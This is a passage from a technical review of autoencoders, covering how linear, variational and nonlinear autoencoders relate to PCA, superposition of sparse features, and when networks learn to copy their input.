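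This shrinkage makes the axes recoverable from the decoder alone. Suppose training ends at the rotated solution with proportions 0.8 and 0.6. In coordinates along u₁ and u₂, the decoder columns are about (0.75, −0.52) and (0.57, 0.69), and neither is a principal component. But the product DDᵀ is

    8/9    0
     0    3/4

in those coordinates, and any other rotation of the latents would give the same matrix. Its eigenvectors are u₁ and u₂. A singular value decomposition of D finds them directly, by writing D as a set of perpendicular directions, a stretch along each and a rotation of the latents. The directions are the principal components, and the squared stretches s² are the shares 8/9 and 3/4. The variances follow from v = λ/(1 − s²), which gives 9 and 4.

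With tied weights and no penalty, both stretches would be 1, and any pair of perpendicular directions in the plane would be a valid answer. The decomposition separates u₁ from u₂ because the penalty shrinks the stretch along u₂ more than the stretch along u₁.

Plaut had already observed that the singular vectors of a trained decoder match the principal components, and had offered a theorem to explain it. Kunin and colleagues found from his code that he had trained with an L2 penalty, and he later retracted the theorem. They then trained autoencoders with nine latents on images of handwritten digits, using either no penalty, an L2 penalty on the encoder and decoder matrices separately, or a penalty only on their product DE. The decoder's singular vectors matched the principal components only when the matrices were penalized separately. A penalty on the product also shrinks the components unequally,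 but the latents can still mix in every way that the unpenalized loss allows.

### Removing the last rotation

A singular value decomposition is enough to find the principal components, but making each latent itself a principal component requires an objective whose value changes when the latents are rotated.

Bao and colleagues give each latent its own penalty, with λ₁ < λ₂ < … < λₖ. Components with larger variance keep larger weights, so the objective is lowest when the latents with the smallest penalties represent them. With penalties of 0.5 and 1 in the example, the objective is about 3.72 if the first latent represents u₁ and the second u₂, and 3.83 if they swap. The swapped network is a saddle point, and a slight rotation of the latents lowers the objective. Bao and colleagues proved that if the largest penalty is below the smallest variance to be kept, every local minimum is global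 and has the components in order, with only the sign of each latent undetermined.

Another approach, nested dropout, trains the same latents to work in codes of different lengths. At each step it picks a random cut-off and sets every latent after it to zero. If both cut-offs in the example are equally likely, the average loss is the mean of the losses with one latent and with two. The lowest possible values of these losses are 5 and 1, which average 3. A single network can reach both only because the best single direction, u₁, lies within the best plane, which is spanned by u₁ and u₂. To reach both, its first latent must represent u₁ and its second must represent u₂. The rotated network with proportions 0.8 and 0.6 also has a loss of 1 with both latents, but its loss with the first latent alone is 6.8, so its average is 3.9.

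Rippel, Gelbart and Adams introduced nested dropout in 2014 and proved that its best solution in a linear autoencoder is PCA. Its random cut-offs keep training from settling exactly on the principal subspace, so Bao and colleagues replaced them with the average loss over all cut-offs. In 2020, Oftadeh and colleagues independently proposed the version of this loss that weights all cut-offs equally, and showed that its local minima also give ordered components. Nested dropout doesn't shrink the reconstruction, but it leaves the scale of each latent free because the decoder can undo any rescaling.

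A linear variational autoencoder (VAE) fixes the axes in a different way. Its encoder gives each input a Gaussian distribution of codes, and the decoder receives a random sample from it. The training objective, the evidence lower bound (ELBO), favours accurate reconstructions and penalises code distributions that differ from a standard Gaussian. The ELBO can't exceed the log-probability that the decoder's model gives the data, and equals it only when the encoder's distribution matches the posterior, the model's exact distribution of codes given the input.

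The linear model assumes that each input is Dz + c plus noise of variance σ² in every direction. As *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* points out, rotating the latents changes neither the probability of the data nor the ELBO for an unrestricted encoder, because a standard Gaussian is the same in every direction. But most VAEs use a diagonal covariance in the encoder, meaning that the noise in each latent is independent. The covariance of the true posterior is

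    σ²(DᵀD + σ²I)⁻¹,

which is diagonal only when the decoder columns are perpendicular. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, proved that the best decoder columns are therefore scaled principal components, provided that the variances are distinct.

In the example, the best σ² is the average variance of the discarded components, which is 1. The decoder columns are √8u₁ and √3u₂, and the posterior variances of the latents are 1/9 and 1/4. If we rotate the latents by an angle with cosine 0.8 and sine 0.6, the posterior noise in the two latents has a correlation of −0.37. An encoder with independent noise can't reproduce this correlation, so the ELBO falls by about 0.074 nats per input. *Independent Subspace Analysis for Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019) tracks this gap over a full rotation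 and finds that it vanishes at every quarter turn, where the decoder columns are perpendicular again.

A quarter turn swaps the two latents, so the linear VAE finds the axes but not their order. *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (2024) states that the linear VAE's best decoder is unique up to reordering and sign. Lucas and colleagues also showed that the ELBO has no local maxima beyond those of the underlying probability model, because rotating the decoder's columns slightly towards perpendicular always improves the ELBO.

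The table shows what each constraint leaves undetermined in the example, with the best weights in each case. The VAE results are for a decoder that receives the average code instead of a random sample.

| Constraint | Freedom left in the latents | Shares of u₁ and u₂ returned | Reconstruction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any invertible mixing | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| Tied weights | Rotations and reflections | 1 and 1 | 1 |
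| Equal L2 penalty, λ = 1 | Rotations and reflections | 0.89 and 0.75 | 1.36 |
| Unequal L2 penalties, 0.5 and 1 | Signs | 0.94 and 0.75 | 1.28 |
| Nested dropout | Scale and sign of each latent | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| Linear VAE, σ² = 1 | Order and signs | 0.89 and 0.75 | 1.36 |

The VAE shrinks the components exactly as the equal penalty does when σ² = λ, and it likewise loses any component whose variance is below σ². If σ² is fixed too high, training can leave latents permanently unused, a form of posterior collapse. Lucas and colleagues show that learning σ² along with the weights turns the points where training would settle in this way into saddles.

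### Why the axes take so long to emerge

These theorems describe where training ends, but reaching that point can take a very long time. With penalties of 0.5 and 1, the objective in the example starts near 14 and ends near 3.7, and ordering the latents correctly accounts for only about 0.1 of that drop. Bao and colleagues compare the objective to a narrow, nearly circular valley. Gradient descent quickly reaches the valley floor, where the network has the right subspace, and then moves slowly along it towards the right rotation.

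The condition number measures this difficulty. It is the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature of the objective at the minimum. The largest curvature limits the step size, and the smallest determines how much progress each step makes in the flattest direction, so the number of steps needed grows roughly in proportion to the ratio. For unequal penalties, Bao and colleagues proved that the condition number is at least

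    2(k − 1)(v₁ − vₖ) × [(v₂ − vₖ) + … + (vₖ₋₁ − vₖ)] / (v₁vₖ).

With four latents and variances 4, 3, 2 and 1, this is

    2 × 3 × 3 × (2 + 1) / (4 × 1) = 13.5.

That isn't a large number, but the bound assumes the best possible penalties, and choosing those requires knowing the variances in advance. For evenly spaced penalties of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the curvature formulas in the same proof give a condition number of at least about 830. Even with the best penalties, the bound grows quickly with the size of the code, reaching about 6,200 for 20 latents with variances 20, 19, …, 1.

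Nested dropout has a similar problem. The corresponding bound is 8v₁(k − 1)²/(v₁ − vₖ), which is 96 for the four-latent case and grows at least quadratically with the number of latents. The delay barely affects the training or validation loss, so someone watching only the loss could stop training long before the axes are right.

Bao and colleagues also proposed an update rule, the rotation augmented gradient, that rotates the latents directly. At each step it applies the ordinary gradient of the reconstruction loss, then adds a small rotation to the encoder and the opposite rotation to the decoder. For each pair of latents, the amount of rotation is proportional to their covariance, and the direction moves variance from the later latent to the earlier one. In the rotated example, the latents have variances 7.2 and 5.8 and a covariance of 2.4. The rule rotates them until the covariance is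 zero and the variances are 9 and 4. Because the two rotations cancel in the product DE, they don't affect the reconstruction loss when the steps are small. The rule isn't the gradient of any loss function.

In their experiment with 20 latents on handwritten digits, this rule aligned the latents with the principal components faster than unequal penalties did when both used gradient descent with momentum. An equal penalty never aligned them, as the theory predicts. Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, made the penalised networks align much faster. But it didn't solve the scaling problem on synthetic data with 1,000 dimensions. With enough latents, neither unequal penalties nor the averaged form of nested dropout reached even moderate alignment (an average squared cosine similarity of 0.7 with the components) within 50,000 passes through the data.

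These methods also rely on the network being linear. *PCAE* argues that unequal penalties and the modified losses don't extend to nonlinear autoencoders, where the variance still to be explained depends on the representation already learned.

### Principal components and the causes of the data

All these methods find perpendicular axes ordered by variance, even when the causes of the data act along other directions. For example, the two quantities from the introduction each have variance 5, and their covariance is 3. Their principal components are (1, 1) and (1, −1). Two independent causes acting along those directions, with variances 4 and 1, would produce this covariance matrix. So would two independent causes acting along (3, 1) and (1, 3), each with variance ½. These directions are only 53 degrees apart, and neither is a principal component. In the second case, latents aligned with (1,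 1) and (1, −1) respond to the sum and difference of the causes, respectively.

In a linear network, every objective in this section depends on the data only through its mean and covariance, so none of these constraints can distinguish the two cases. The order of the latents does not identify the causes either. In the second case, the causes are equally strong, but the components have variances of 8 and 2 along their unit directions.

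A cause can also be impossible to identify from the covariance. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* constructs data with such a cause, a hidden direction, and proves that a linear autoencoder's weights overlap with that direction no more than random weights would.

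## Nonlinear autoencoders with a narrow hidden layer

An autoencoder with one narrow nonlinear hidden layer and a linear decoder can't reconstruct the data better than PCA, and training often makes it approximate PCA. A nonlinear activation function is the natural remedy to try because a linear autoencoder can't find structure that the covariance of the data doesn't show. The usual account, given for example in the review *Deep Learning for Computer Vision*, is that an autoencoder with a nonlinear hidden layer behaves differently from PCA, but this is often wrong for this architecture.

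The first half of that claim has a short proof. The reconstruction is Dz + c, so it lies in the flat k-dimensional surface through c along the columns of D. This holds no matter how the encoder computes z, so the best-plane argument for the linear autoencoder still applies, and the loss can't fall below the PCA error for k components. In the running example, with variances 9, 4 and 1 and two latents, no hidden activation function can bring the loss below 1. Bourlard and Kamp proved this in 1988, and Bourlard and Kabil restated it in *Autoencoders reloaded* (2022) for readers who know these networks as autoencoders.

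This bound doesn't tell us whether training reaches the PCA error, or what the latents encode when it does.

### Sigmoidal latents retreat into their linear range

In *The dynamics of representation learning in shallow, non-linear autoencoders*, Refinetti and Goldt worked out how these networks train. Their synthetic inputs are Gaussian, with a few directions of very large variance (called spikes) plus weak background noise. The network has no output bias, and they study the limit where the number of input dimensions grows without bound while the number of latents stays fixed. Each step of gradient descent uses a new input. They used methods from statistical physics to derive equations for the loss over time, which they conjecture but don't prove are exact in high dimensions. In a simulation with 1,000 input dimensions and three latents, the equations closely matched the simulated loss.

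The activation function was a scaled error function, g(s) = erf(s/√2), which is a sigmoid that rises from −1 to 1. Despite this nonlinearity, the loss fell in the same steps as in a linear network, with plateaus near the errors of PCA with successively more components. The plateaus are clear only when the leading variances are well separated.

Refinetti and Goldt studied the end of training using one latent and data with one spike, so there were no components to mix. The error first fell exponentially, then much more slowly, as a power of time. During the slow phase, it matched the error of a network whose weights had pointed along the leading component from the start. So the weights first align with the component, and after that only their lengths change, with the encoder weights shrinking and the decoder weights growing.

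The reason is that g is almost a straight line near zero, where g(s) ≈ 0.8s. A latent with small encoder weights stays in this range on nearly every input, so it's effectively linear, and large decoder weights restore the lost scale. Suppose one latent encodes the component u₁, which has variance 9, as g(ax₁). For Gaussian data we can compute the best decoder weight for each encoder weight a, and the error that remains in this component:

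| Encoder weight a | Best decoder weight | Error left in u₁ |
|---|---|---|
| very large | 2.4 | 3.27 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 1.77 |
| 1/3 | 5.1 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 13.1 | 0.01 |

When the encoder weight is very large, the latent is always close to −1 or 1, so the decoder can recover only the sign of x₁. A small encoder weight lets the decoder recover x₁ almost exactly. The error approaches zero as the encoder weight shrinks, but no finite weights make it exactly zero, so the decoder weights keep growing throughout training.

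The decoder weight d grows slowly, in proportion to the sixth root of time. For small a, the remaining error is proportional to a⁴, or equivalently to 1/d⁴. The slope of the error with respect to d is therefore proportional to 1/d⁵, and so is the growth rate of d, which gives the sixth root. Refinetti and Goldt also found an exponent of about 1/6 in their scaling analysis and in simulations. Doubling the decoder weight takes 64 times as long and cuts the remaining error by a factor of 16.

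A network with tied weights can't stay in its linear range by shrinking the encoder's weights and growing the decoder's. For a tied latent to return its input at the right scale while staying linear, its weight size a must satisfy 0.8a² = 1, so a is about 1.1. At that size, a component of variance 9 pushes the latent well outside its linear range on most inputs. In the simulations, a sigmoidal network with tied weights did barely better than chance. On greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs, a tied network with five latents had a higher error than PCA with one component, while an untied network matched PCA with five.

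The rescaling argument explains why a tied network can't reach the PCA error, but it doesn't fully explain why the network's error is so high. A tied latent that points along u₁ could still recover about 71% of that component's variance, mostly by encoding its sign. Training apparently doesn't find such solutions, so the failure is partly due to gradient descent.

### ReLU latents need large positive biases

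A ReLU is not linear around zero, where it has a kink, but it is exactly linear for positive inputs. A ReLU latent can therefore be made linear by adding an encoder bias large enough to keep its input almost always positive. If the latent for u₁ has a bias of 9, which is three standard deviations, the ReLU sets it to zero on only about one input in 740. Refinetti and Goldt found that when they trained a network with five latents, the encoder biases became large and positive, and the loss came close to the PCA error.

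The loss didn't quite reach that level because these biases also add a constant vector Db to every reconstruction. The networks in the experiment had no output bias c, which could have canceled this vector by taking the value −Db, as in a linear autoencoder.

Without trained biases, a ReLU network with k latents got roughly the PCA error for k/2 components. Refinetti and Goldt suggest that only about half the latents have a positive input and can use the linear range. There is also a direct construction with this error, based on the identity

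    ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s) = s.

A pair of latents with opposite weights can therefore reconstruct one component exactly. In the running example, using both latents for u₁ leaves a loss of 4 + 1 = 5, the PCA error for one component. Using one latent for each of the first two components would be worse, because each latent would return only the positive half of its component, leaving a loss of 4.5 + 2 + 1 = 7.5.

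The paper concludes that ReLU autoencoders need both untied weights and trained biases, but its comparison supports only the need for trained biases. It tests tied weights without biases, untied weights without biases, and untied weights with biases, but not tied weights with trained biases. Once the biases have made the latents linear and an output bias cancels the constant, tying the weights doesn't raise the lowest possible loss.

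### Photographs as Gaussian data

Gaussian data favour PCA because a Gaussian distribution has no structure beyond its mean and covariance. Photographs have further structure, so they make a fairer test. Refinetti and Goldt trained sigmoidal networks with two, four and six latents on 10,000 greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. Their equations, which used only the covariance matrix of the images, still predicted the loss throughout training.

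They also trained linear, sigmoidal and ReLU networks from the same starting weights, once on the photographs and once on Gaussian noise with the same covariance. The learning curves were essentially identical, even with 128 latents. Judging by the loss, these networks made no use of edges, objects or anything else that distinguishes a photograph from this noise.

Because these networks end up nearly linear, their latents also have the rotation problem of linear ones. Refinetti and Goldt removed it by truncating the error signal. In ordinary training, every latent's update uses the difference between the input and the full reconstruction. In the truncated version, the update for latent j uses

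    x − (the reconstruction from latents 1 to j only).

As with nested dropout, the first latent has to reconstruct the input without the others, so the latents learn the components in order. The rule extends Sanger's 1989 rule for linear networks, which others had already adapted to linear autoencoders.

In a test on synthetic data whose principal components were sine waves, the first latent's weights converged to the leading sine wave under the truncated rule, but to a mixture of several under ordinary training. Both networks reached the PCA error, although the loss sometimes rose temporarily under the truncated rule, which doesn't follow the gradient of the squared error. The truncated rule helped when latents were discarded. In another test, networks with 64 latents were trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, and then used to reconstruct a sweatshirt from the first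 five latents alone. The network trained with the truncated rule produced a recognisable sweatshirt, while the ordinary one mixed in traces of trousers.

### Two features in one latent

The argument that limits these networks to the PCA error assumes a linear decoder. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, put the nonlinearity on the output instead. Their network has a linear encoder, tied weights and a ReLU after the decoder:

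    z = Ex
    reconstruction = ReLU(Eᵀz + c)

The data are different too. Each input coordinate stands for one feature, such as the presence of a dog's floppy ear in an image. The features are sparse, meaning each is zero on most inputs. When a feature is active, its value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

The smallest interesting case has two features and one latent. For simplicity, suppose each feature independently equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The latent's encoder weights are 1 for the first feature and −1 for the second, and there are no biases. The code is then z = x₁ − x₂, and the two outputs are ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z).

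| Input | Probability | Code | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1 − p)² | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | p(1 − p) | 1 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | p(1 − p) | −1 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| (1, 1) | p² | 0 | (0, 0) | 2 |

Only the last row contributes to the loss, which is 2p². A linear autoencoder with one latent does no better than PCA. The features are independent and each has variance p(1 − p), so the data vary equally in every direction. One latent can preserve one direction, and the variance p(1 − p) of the other is lost. The code that holds both features is better when

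    2p² < p(1 − p),   that is, when p < 1/3.

At p = 0.1, its loss is 0.02, compared with 0.09 for PCA, and it explains 0.89 of the variance, compared with 0.5 for PCA. At p = 0.5, PCA has the lower loss, 0.25 compared with 0.5.

The method needs both the ReLU and the sparsity. Without the ReLU, the input (1, 0) would produce (1, −1), because activating one feature also pushes the other's output down. The ReLU replaces that −1 with the correct value, 0. But it can't help when both features are active and cancel in the code. Sparsity makes this rare. When p is 0.1, it happens on about 5% of the inputs with at least one active feature.

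The threshold of 1/3 is specific to this example. If we allow a small positive output bias, the code with both features has the lower error up to p ≈ 0.38, because the bias reduces the error on (1, 1) by more than it increases the error on other inputs. If active features are instead uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, as in the original experiments, the same weights without biases give the lower error up to p = 4/7, because two active features usually have different values and so cancel only partly.

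### More features than latents

The same calculation explains larger networks. Let eᵢ be the column of E for feature i, which is the direction that stores this feature in the code. In a linear network with tied weights, Elhage and colleagues describe the loss for equally important features as the sum of two terms:

    Σᵢ (1 − |eᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (eᵢ · eⱼ)²

The reconstruction loss has two terms. The first falls when the network represents more features at full length. The second measures interference, the amount by which one feature disturbs the others' outputs. In a linear autoencoder, interference raises the loss equally whether the dot product between two features' weight vectors is positive or negative, and storing more features than there are latents never lowers the loss.

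With a ReLU on the output, consider an input where only feature i is active, with value 1. The interference term becomes

    Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(eᵢ · eⱼ + cⱼ)².

If the output biases are zero, a negative dot product adds no error, because the ReLU sets it to zero. A negative bias acts as a threshold that can also remove small positive dot products. The sparser the features, the more the loss depends on inputs with a single active feature.

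When a network has five dense features of unequal importance and two latents, its solution resembles PCA, in that the two most important features get perpendicular directions and the others are not represented. When each feature is zero 80% of the time, the network stores four features as two antipodal pairs, each with exactly opposite directions, as in the smallest case. At 90%, it stores all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. In a larger comparison, with 20 features and five latents, a linear network always learned the five most important features, however sparse the data were. The ReLU network learned the same five when the features were dense, and learned more features as sparsity increased.

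To study the geometry, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 latents. They defined the dimensionality of feature i as

    |eᵢ|² / Σⱼ (êᵢ · eⱼ)²,

where êᵢ is eᵢ scaled to length 1 and the sum includes feature i itself. The denominator measures how much of everything the network stores lies along this feature's direction. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, and each member of an antipodal pair scores 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. The measured values clustered at a few fractions, which correspond to regular shapes:

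| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions used | Dimensionality of each feature | Dot products between unit directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | −0.33 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | −0.5 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | −1 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | 0.31 and −0.81 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | some positive, some negative |

Large networks combine many copies of these shapes in perpendicular subspaces, so each feature interferes with only a few others. This resembles the Thomson problem in physics, which is to place electrons on a sphere as far apart as possible.

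Across the whole network, the average number of dimensions per feature stayed near 1/2 over a wide range of sparsity. This is probably because at most 2k non-zero vectors in k dimensions can have pairwise dot products that are all zero or negative, a limit that k antipodal pairs reach. With up to two features per latent, the network can therefore avoid all interference on inputs with a single active feature. Beyond that, some features must interfere positively, as neighbours in the pentagon do.

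Changes in sparsity can abruptly change the best arrangement of features. With five features in two dimensions, each active 5% of the time, the best arrangement is a regular pentagon. If one feature becomes rarer, the others move towards it. When it is about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the best arrangement switches to two antipodal pairs that leave out the rare feature.

Training doesn't always find the best arrangement. Elhage and colleagues report that gradient descent has trouble moving from one shape to another, so they trained several networks for each setting and selected among them. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) therefore treats their phase diagrams, which map the outcome against sparsity and importance, as records of what training reached rather than proofs of what is optimal. Elhage and colleagues also suspect that the exact shapes may be peculiar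 to this small model. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replicated the basic results but found that the phase diagrams look quite different with other activation functions.

Later papers analyze the same network more precisely. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) counts how many features a network effectively represents when all are equally important. If this number is no greater than the number of latents, the features can have perpendicular directions. Otherwise, the directions must overlap, and the network may represent some or all of the features, depending on the data and the number of latents. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) observes that the learned directions sometimes resemble an equiangular tight frame, a set of vectors spread so evenly that every pair overlaps by the same amount. When some features are more common than others, this pattern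 can hold among the common ones alone.

### When the network returns to PCA

In the smallest case, storing two features in opposite directions fails only when both are active. How often that happens depends on their correlation as well as their frequency. The loss is zero for any p if the features are never active together, but if they always are, the code is always zero, so it carries no information.

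Elhage and colleagues tested this with features that switch on and off together but take independent values when active. Networks with ample capacity represented these features in perpendicular directions. Networks without enough capacity for that used directions that were side by side. With even less capacity, networks stored only the principal component of the two features a and b, (a + b)/√2, and discarded the difference.

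In one experiment, six features formed three such pairs in a network with two latents. When the features were active less than about 5% of the time, the network stored all six separately, in a hexagon with each pair side by side. As the features became more frequent, the pairs collapsed one at a time. Above about 25%, all three had collapsed, and above about 50% the solution was essentially PCA. So the same architecture can move gradually between PCA and superposition as the data change.

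A similar collapse can happen to independent features. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind calculated the exact loss for two features and one latent without biases. Besides the expected solutions, he found one where both weights are about 1/√2, so the latent encodes the sum of the features. This solution appears when both features are important and not very sparse.

This is also a linear solution. Without an output bias, the network can't subtract the mean, so it has to reconstruct the mean through the latent. Neither feature is ever negative, so their mean lies along (1, 1). If each feature equals 1 with probability p, the mean square of the data is p + p² along that direction and p − p² perpendicular to it. The best linear code without biases therefore stores the sum and has a loss of p − p², the same as PCA. Adding biases removes the preference for the sum, because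 the variance is the same in every direction.

### Sparse data or a nonlinear output?

Refinetti and Goldt used Gaussian data and a linear decoder, while Elhage and colleagues used sparse data and a nonlinear output, so a direct comparison doesn't show whether the data or the network matters. *Compression of Structured Data with Autoencoders* (Kögler, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2024) makes it possible to separate the two effects.

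Their latents output only a sign, −1 or 1. This removes the escape that sigmoidal latents use, because shrinking the weights doesn't change a sign. The input coordinates are independent, with mean zero and variance 1, so PCA has no preferred directions. If r is the number of latents divided by the number of inputs, the best possible loss on Gaussian data is

    1 − 2r/π

per input coordinate. *Fundamental Limits of Two-layer Autoencoders, and Achieving Them with Gradient Methods* (2022) had already shown that gradient methods can reach the minimum on Gaussian data of this kind.

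Kögler and colleagues then made the data sparse by setting each coordinate to zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise drawing it from a Gaussian wide enough to keep the variance at 1. They proved that with a linear decoder, in the limit of many dimensions, gradient descent from random weights follows the same path as it would on non-sparse Gaussian data and ends at the same loss, 1 − 2r/π. The theorem covers r < 1 and a version of gradient descent that solves for the best decoder after each encoder step.

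A calculation for a single latent explains the result. A latent that gives the sign of w·x, where w is a unit vector, can reduce the total squared error by

    (average of |w·x|)².

If w mixes many coordinates, w·x is close to Gaussian even though each coordinate is sparse, and this reduction is 2/π ≈ 0.64. If w picks out a single sparse coordinate, the reduction is only 2p/π, because the latent doesn't help reconstruction when that coordinate is zero. So mixtures are always at least as good as single coordinates here.

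Adding a nonlinearity after the decoder can lower the loss when the data are sparse. With as many latents as inputs, each decoder output equals about 0.8 times the true coordinate plus Gaussian noise from the other coordinates, with a standard deviation of 0.6. A linear decoder can only rescale this output. A nonlinear function can treat small and large outputs differently, which helps because most coordinates are zero, so a small output is probably noise and a large one is probably real. Kögler and colleagues trained such a function together with the weights and got a loss below 1 − 2r/π. Their formula for the best function gives an improvement at every level of sparsity they plotted. It gives none on fully Gaussian data, because the best function there is a straight line.

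They saw the same contrast on CIFAR-10 photographs of dogs. They first transformed the images so that all directions had equal variance, then blanked out random pixels to make them sparse. The loss with a linear decoder matched the prediction for Gaussian data, but with a nonlinear output it was lower on the sparse images than on the originals.

This kind of network therefore needs both sparse data and a nonlinear output to reach a lower loss than the linear decoder. Nonlinearities other than the ReLU can also work. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (2026), for instance, studies outputs raised to an odd power. Cubing a value keeps its sign, so it doesn't discard negative interference, but it shrinks small values much more than large ones.

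Sparse and Gaussian data can have the same covariance, so covariance can't determine whether sharing helps. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a simplified model in which this depends on the features' fourth moment, the average fourth power of their values. The fourth moment is large relative to the squared variance when a feature is usually zero but occasionally far from it. According to the review, the threshold depends on the loss and on how the data are centred, so it doesn't carry over directly to other networks.

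### Better reconstruction, but still mixed latents

The network with a ReLU on its output reconstructs sparse data better than PCA, but its latents aren't easier to interpret. With two features and one latent, the latent is x₁ − x₂, which rises with one feature and falls with the other. With four features and two latents, the best code can put one antipodal pair of features on each latent. Rotating this code by 45 degrees in both the encoder and decoder leaves every reconstruction unchanged, as in a linear autoencoder with tied weights, but makes each latent respond to all four features.

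Each feature has a direction in the code, given by a column of E. We can read these directions off in the toy model because each input coordinate is a known feature. Someone with only the codes would see two numbers per input, with nothing to show which directions in the plane correspond to single features.

The networks of Kögler and colleagues also show that a lower loss does not guarantee interpretable latents. On sparse Gaussian data, the nonlinear output lowered the loss, but the trained encoder was still a random rotation of the inputs, so almost every latent mixed almost every coordinate.

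They also found an exception, on data where each coordinate is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise takes one of two opposite values, ±1/√p. A latent that encodes one such coordinate reduces the squared error by p, compared with 2/π for a latent that encodes a mixture. With a linear decoder and 200 latents for 200 inputs, gradient descent found mixtures when p was below 2/π ≈ 0.64 and one coordinate per latent when p was above it. At p = 0.8, the loss first stalled at 0.36, the value for mixtures, then dropped to 0.2 as each latent came to encode a single coordinate. The latents recovered individual coordinates without any penalty on the code, but only because the activation function, a sign, describes a coordinate that is nearly always −1 or 1 very well. Making the coordinates sparser led to mixtures, so sparse data alone don't give latents that match the underlying coordinates.

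Elhage and colleagues also tried to align the latents with features by adding a second ReLU, in the hidden layer. With this ReLU, the weights can no longer be rotated freely without changing the network's output, so individual latents can acquire a meaning. They trained a network with ten features and five latents 1,000 times at each level of sparsity to find the best solution. When the features were fairly dense, many latents represented one feature each. As the features became sparser, more latents represented several.

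This alignment was fragile. They found that if the hidden layer has biases, training makes them all positive, and the latents become linear in the same way as Refinetti and Goldt's. Removing the biases doesn't always prevent this, because with enough features the network can use the average of many of them in place of a bias.

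## Autoencoders with enough capacity to copy their input

A narrow linear autoencoder has to discard part of its input, and the data determine which part. A linear autoencoder with at least as many latents as input dimensions can keep the whole input. In the running example, where the components have variances 9, 4 and 1, a third latent lowers the best loss from 1 to 0. The same weights would perfectly reconstruct any other data, so the best solution no longer depends on the data.

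### Exact copies

A linear autoencoder copies every input if DE = I. When k = m, the encoder is invertible and the decoder is its inverse, as in the introduction. When there are more latents than input dimensions, E can be any matrix with m linearly independent columns, and more than one D satisfies DE = I.

In an appendix to *Identity Crisis*, Zhang and colleagues construct a ReLU network that copies its input by giving each input dimension two latents with opposite weights. The previous section used one such pair to reconstruct a single component. The input (6, −2, 1) becomes the code (6, 0, 1, 0, 2, 0), and the decoder subtracts the last three numbers from the first three. An m-dimensional input takes 2m latents. At least half of them are zero on every input, so a code can be fairly sparse and still only copy the input.

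The same trick works along any axes. For any invertible m × m matrix A,

    x = A⁻¹[ReLU(Ax) − ReLU(−Ax)].

With two latents for each direction, the ReLU no longer prevents mixings that produce negative numbers. If the inputs have a limited range, m latents are enough, because large encoder biases can keep every latent positive.

*Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) warns that autoencoders need regularisation to prevent them from learning the identity function, which would be useless. But constructions of the identity function show only that a network could copy its input. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence that trained networks store the identity in the constructed form, and whether training finds the identity at all depends on the architecture and the data.

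### Wide networks with tied weights

Nguyen (2021) proved in *Analysis of feature learning in weight-tied autoencoders via the mean field lens* that training can lead a very wide ReLU autoencoder with tied weights to copy its input. The network's output is the average of w ReLU(w·x) over all latents, where x is the input and w is a latent's weight vector. The network has no biases, its weights start at random, and each training step uses a new Gaussian input. Without a penalty on the weights, it approaches the identity as training continues, provided that it has enough latents and the training steps are small enough.

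The output is linear even though every latent crosses the kink of its ReLU on about half the inputs. Because the weights start out spread symmetrically, almost every w has a near-opposite −w elsewhere in the network. Together the two contribute

    w ReLU(w·x) − w ReLU(−w·x) = w(w·x),

which is linear in x. Averaged over the whole network, the output is ½Mx, where M is the average of wwᵀ. Training preserves this symmetry and moves M towards 2I. Vincent and colleagues had expected in 2010 that tying the weights would discourage linear solutions, but this argument shows that it doesn't in a wide network. At the end, the weight vectors still point in random directions, so the network has perfect reconstructions and latents that single out nothing in the data.

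Nguyen's formula for the share of each component that the network recovers follows the same S-shaped curve as in a linear network, so the network learns components with large variance first. In one simulation, 60 input directions had variance 1.3 and the other 140 had variance 0.1, on a common scale. After 500 steps, the formula gives a share above 99.9% for the high-variance directions and about 5% for the low-variance ones. Stopping training at that point would approximately select the principal subspace. An L2 penalty makes this selection permanent, with the same kind of shrinkage and cut-off as in the linear case.

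The theory predicted the results on handwritten digits well, even though digits aren't Gaussian. A network with 20,000 latents, trained only on digits and without a penalty, also reproduced pictures that weren't digits. Training with a penalty made the network reconstruct those pictures as barely recognisable mixtures of digit features.

The activation function can also limit copying. A wide network with tanh, a sigmoid function, as its latent activation learns to preserve an input's direction but multiplies its length by a factor that depends on that length. The factor is 1 only for inputs about as long as the training inputs.

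### How many examples copying takes

Nguyen's network gets a new example at every step, so its data eventually cover every direction. With a fixed training set, the loss constrains the network only on the examples in that set.

The simplest case is a single m × m matrix W that maps x to Wx, trained on one example x̂. The gradient is (W − I)x̂x̂ᵀ, so gradient descent changes the response only to the part of an input that lies along x̂. If W₀ contains the starting weights, Zhang and colleagues show that the trained network computes

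    (part of x along x̂) + W₀(part of x perpendicular to x̂).

If the starting weights are random, the network outputs mostly noise for an input unlike the training example. Starting from W₀ = 0, it instead projects its input onto the line through the example, so after training on (3, 0, 0) it returns (3, 0, 0) for the input (3, 1, 0). Radhakrishnan and colleagues proved that with several examples the network projects onto their span, and that a similar result holds with a sigmoid output. In three dimensions, three linearly independent examples are enough to make the network copy every input.

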